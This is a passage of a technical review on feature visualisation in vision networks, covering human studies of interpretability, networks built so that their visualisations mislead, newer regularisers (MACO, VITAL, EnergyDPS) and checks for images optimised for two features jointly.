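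Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every network. Synthesised images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but still far less than photographs.

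Photographs have an advantage here because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair, since the usual aim is to explain how a network handles natural images. The comparison is less fair to a joint image of a combination no photograph contains. They also found that channels chosen by hand for being interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones. This is mildly reassuring about published demonstrations, although the test did not cover hand-picked pairs.

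Some of the accuracy in the first task comes from elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. Participants could still compare the two choices with the weakly activating images and reject the one that looked similar.

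Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers, and showed participants a synthesised image for each feature, nine photographs that activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active. In the clicking task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click at a point of average activation scores 50 and one at the peak scores 100. In the naming task, they described the feature in a few words, and a program measured how well the description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

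Median clicking scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Naming scores were between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with about 0.19 for a description of a different feature. The four newer general-purpose models did worse on both tasks than the labelled-data model of the same size. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest median clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions. A joint image that looks obvious to its maker may therefore still mislead.

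Because participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, we can't tell from the scores how much the synthesised image contributed. In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues also report that models whose features are active in small regions scored higher on both tasks. The rank correlations were 0.91 and 0.99, but they were based on only six models. If the same applies to joint images, two features side by side, such as screws lying on corn, should be easier to interpret than a fused pair, such as an arch made of corn.

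Neither these four studies nor the three smaller ones described below tested an image made for two or more chosen features at once. Borowski and colleagues list combinations of units among the topics for future work. A rough calculation suggests that joint images would be considerably harder to read. If participants either recognise a channel or guess, 82 per cent accuracy means they recognise 64 per cent of channels. They would then recognise both of two unrelated channels about 41 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives only 8 per cent when participants see one reference image, and researchers usually publish a joint image as a single picture. A direct test would show people a joint image and ask them to choose between a photograph that activates both features and one that activates only one of them.

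### Whether the network handles them like photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the visualisation of a neuron has nothing to do with its response to photographs. In their main example, a new neuron $A$ draws on a neuron $F$ that responds to feathers and a neuron $D$ that responds to doughnuts. A small classifier $E$ outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images. With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

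$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

On a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. Activation maximisation starts from noise, so $E$ is 0, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The optimised image therefore shows doughnuts, although $A$ responds only to feathers when shown photographs. Geirhos and colleagues gave every output neuron of InceptionV1 a circuit like this, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

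The substitution would also affect a joint objective. An image optimised for $A$ plus a neuron for mosaics would combine doughnuts with mosaics. It might show the two fusing or competing, but the researcher never meant to study that pair.

A second method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually cause much higher activations than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added a component to each channel that stays at zero for photographs and takes over at higher activations. All 512 channels of one ResNet-50 layer then produced nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. Maximising two of these channels together would presumably produce that picture again, with an attained share close to 1, so the pair would look perfectly compatible. Stopping the ascent at activations that photographs can reach would probably prevent this.

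Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such circuits, so the researchers also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimised images for its class outputs and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations from an image optimised for a cat class were about as similar to those from a cat photograph as a pizza photograph's would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

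Some difference is expected, because an optimised image often repeats one motif and has no normal background. The test also covers only class outputs and one visualisation method. Images that start from a photograph may show less difference, since Hamblin, Fel and colleagues found that the network processes their images along much the same route as natural images. Still, the result matters for joint images because it concerns the layers where two features would compete. An apparent conflict between two features might come from earlier neurons that the network hardly uses on photographs of either one.

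A researcher could apply the same check to a joint image by comparing it with photographs that contain both features. If there are none, the researcher could make composites by hand and use those instead.

Geirhos and colleagues then considered what a viewer could learn from perfect visualisations. Suppose someone knows which images maximise and minimise a function, and its value on each. If they guess the midpoint of these two values for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. They also prove that no interpretation guarantees a correct prediction of whether the function's value on a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function is linear doesn't help if the image has more than one pixel.

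An example with two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), shows why, and what it means for a sum:

| Pair of features | Separate images | Joint image | Attained share | Activations on the image (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ | (1, 1) for both | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ twice | (1, 1) for both | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The features in the first pair depend mostly on different pixels, while those in the second pair are identical, but both pairs have the same separate images, joint image and attained share. Telling the pairs apart requires another image, such as (1, 0).

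These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for all networks, but a visualisation may still support good guesses about a particular one. Participants in the human studies performed better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with other methods. For a joint image, this means treating an apparent interaction as a hypothesis.

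### What the regulariser contributes

Older regularisers often fail on recent networks, and three newer methods restrict the image in different ways. Their papers don't test images optimised for two chosen network features at once, so the effects on such images suggested below are inferences.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced MACO, the magnitude-constrained optimisation to which Hamblin and colleagues refer in their study of feature pairs. It fixes the magnitude $r$ of each wave at its average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

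$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the ascent can still draw recognisable shapes, but it can't fill the image with fine noise. In a study with 174 participants, who did the task with covered photographs for class outputs, MACO images led to significantly better predictions than images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The older images did not help significantly more than no images at all.

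More natural images produced weaker activation. For one vision transformer, removing MACO's random crops and added noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images look less like photographs.

In a joint image, MACO would make the features share a fixed amount of contrast at every frequency. This rules out a mostly blank image, even if both features would respond best to one. The surplus contrast might appear as a texture that neither feature responds to. If the program fixes the magnitudes for colour as well as brightness, it also can't produce a completely grey image. The black-and-white mosaic would then come out tinted, and a researcher might attribute the tint to a conflict between the two features when the regulariser caused it.

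*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses reference photographs instead of maximising the activation. These can be pictures of one class or patches that strongly activate a channel. The method adjusts the image until the channels in several layers have about the same distribution of activations as on the references. To do this, it sorts both sets of values and matches them by rank. If a channel has activations of 2, 7, 0 and 3 at four positions and the reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 5, the targets for those positions are 0, 5, 0 and 1. This limits how often a pattern appears but leaves its location free. For channels inside the network, the method also weights activations by their relevance to the chosen channel, so that grass behind a bird doesn't end up in the picture of a beak.

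ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent of MACO's. This comparison favours VITAL because its images are optimised to match the activations of real class photographs, whereas MACO raises one class score without lowering the others. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately.

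The choice of references would largely determine the content of a joint image made with VITAL. If every reference contains both features, the method can't reveal a combination that is missing from the photographs. If half the references show one feature and half show the other, VITAL averages their sorted activations, so a channel that peaks at 8 on one half and stays at 0 on the other gets a target peak of 4. The optimisation would aim for both features at half strength, even if the network could activate both fully. The attained share would mean little, because VITAL doesn't maximise activations.

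Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain a feature with a distribution of images rather than a single best one. They consider all distributions for which the feature's average activation reaches a chosen level, and select the one closest to the distribution of natural images $p(x)$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

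$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ increases with the chosen level. Their program, EnergyDPS, samples approximately from this distribution. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image in many small steps, and at each step also moves the image in the direction that raises the activation.

Four human raters scored the clarity of images for 100 sparse-autoencoder features of DINOv3 on a four-point scale. EnergyDPS images averaged about 2.9, while MACO images with similar activations averaged about 2. But the raters disagreed widely, and their individual averages for MACO ranged from 1.0 to 2.8.

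For two features, the exponent would contain the sum $s_1 + s_2$, multiplied by $\beta$. Suppose that natural scenes with only one of the features have a probability of 1 in 100 and a total activation of 10, while scenes with both have a probability of 1 in a million and a total activation of 14. Activation maximisation without this prior would favour scenes with both. With the prior, scenes with one feature are 183 times as likely as scenes with both when $\beta = 1$, but scenes with both are 16 times as likely when $\beta = 3$. A researcher using $\beta = 1$ might therefore conclude that two compatible features exclude each other.

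A strong prior can also make two features look more closely related than they are. An image optimised for car and water features might show a car ferry because ferries appear in the diffusion model's training photographs, even if the classifier never uses the two features together.

The closest published test pairs a network feature with a text description instead of a second feature. Zhou and colleagues optimised images for both a DINOv3 feature and a description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match to the description rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed greatly. A highly activated feature may therefore not look the same in a joint image as it does alone.

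A feature can also look different because it is less active. In another of their examples, the images showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, at low activations and a clear tennis ball at high ones. Most features in a joint image are less active than when optimised alone, so a change like this could be mistaken for an interaction.

The prior affects single features too. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, an automated measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Fel and colleagues similarly note that MACO may miss an unwanted feature if revealing it requires an image with an unnatural spectrum.

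### What photographs cannot show

Photographs can't show whether the network is unable to produce a combination or the collection merely lacks an example of it, as the work on opposed gratings illustrates.

Photographs also combine the features that activate a channel with features that merely accompany them. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of dog eyes, which nearly always appear with dog faces, so strongly activating photographs can't easily show whether a channel responds to the eye or the whole face. An image optimised from noise has no face unless something in the optimisation favours one, so it should show the cause more directly.

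However, their participants predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph no better with synthesised images than with photographs. This weakens the argument's practical value more than its logic. A synthesised image may isolate a cause that people fail to recognise, and a square of fixed size is a crude way to cover an eye because it can also cover part of the face around it.

Joint objectives make an image harder to interpret, because a pattern may appear because it activates one feature, because it activates both, or because the regulariser favours it. Editing the finished image can distinguish these cases. In the InceptionV3 picture with patchy eyes, for example, a researcher could cover the eyes and measure both channels again. Suppose the Mixed 6b channel falls from 8 to 2. If the Mixed 6a channel rises from 5 to 7, the eyes were suppressing it. If it stays at 5, the two features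 conflict little in this image. Repeating the test with different fillings, such as grey, blur or nearby texture, would show whether the cover itself causes part of the change.

### Checks for a joint visualisation

Anyone who presents a joint image as evidence about features should make these checks:

- Report each activation separately, both as a share of that feature's own maximum and next to the highest value it reaches on photographs. Activations far above the natural range may depend on behaviour that photographs never trigger.
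- Use several random starts, and report how often each important detail appears. Even if a detail appears in all of 10 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 runs, the limit is 10 per cent.
- Use regularisers with different weaknesses, such as a frequency penalty, MACO and a diffusion prior. If two features fuse only with the diffusion prior, the fusion probably comes from the prior.
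- Make separate images that stop at the activations reached in the joint image. Any remaining difference in a feature's appearance is then not simply due to weaker activation.
- Run the same procedure on randomly chosen pairs from the same layers, as a baseline for the attained share, and explain how the featured pair was chosen.
- Look for the same effect in photographs, starting with those that have the highest value for the weaker of the two rescaled activations. If hardly any activate both features, add the pattern for one feature to photographs of the other and measure both activations.
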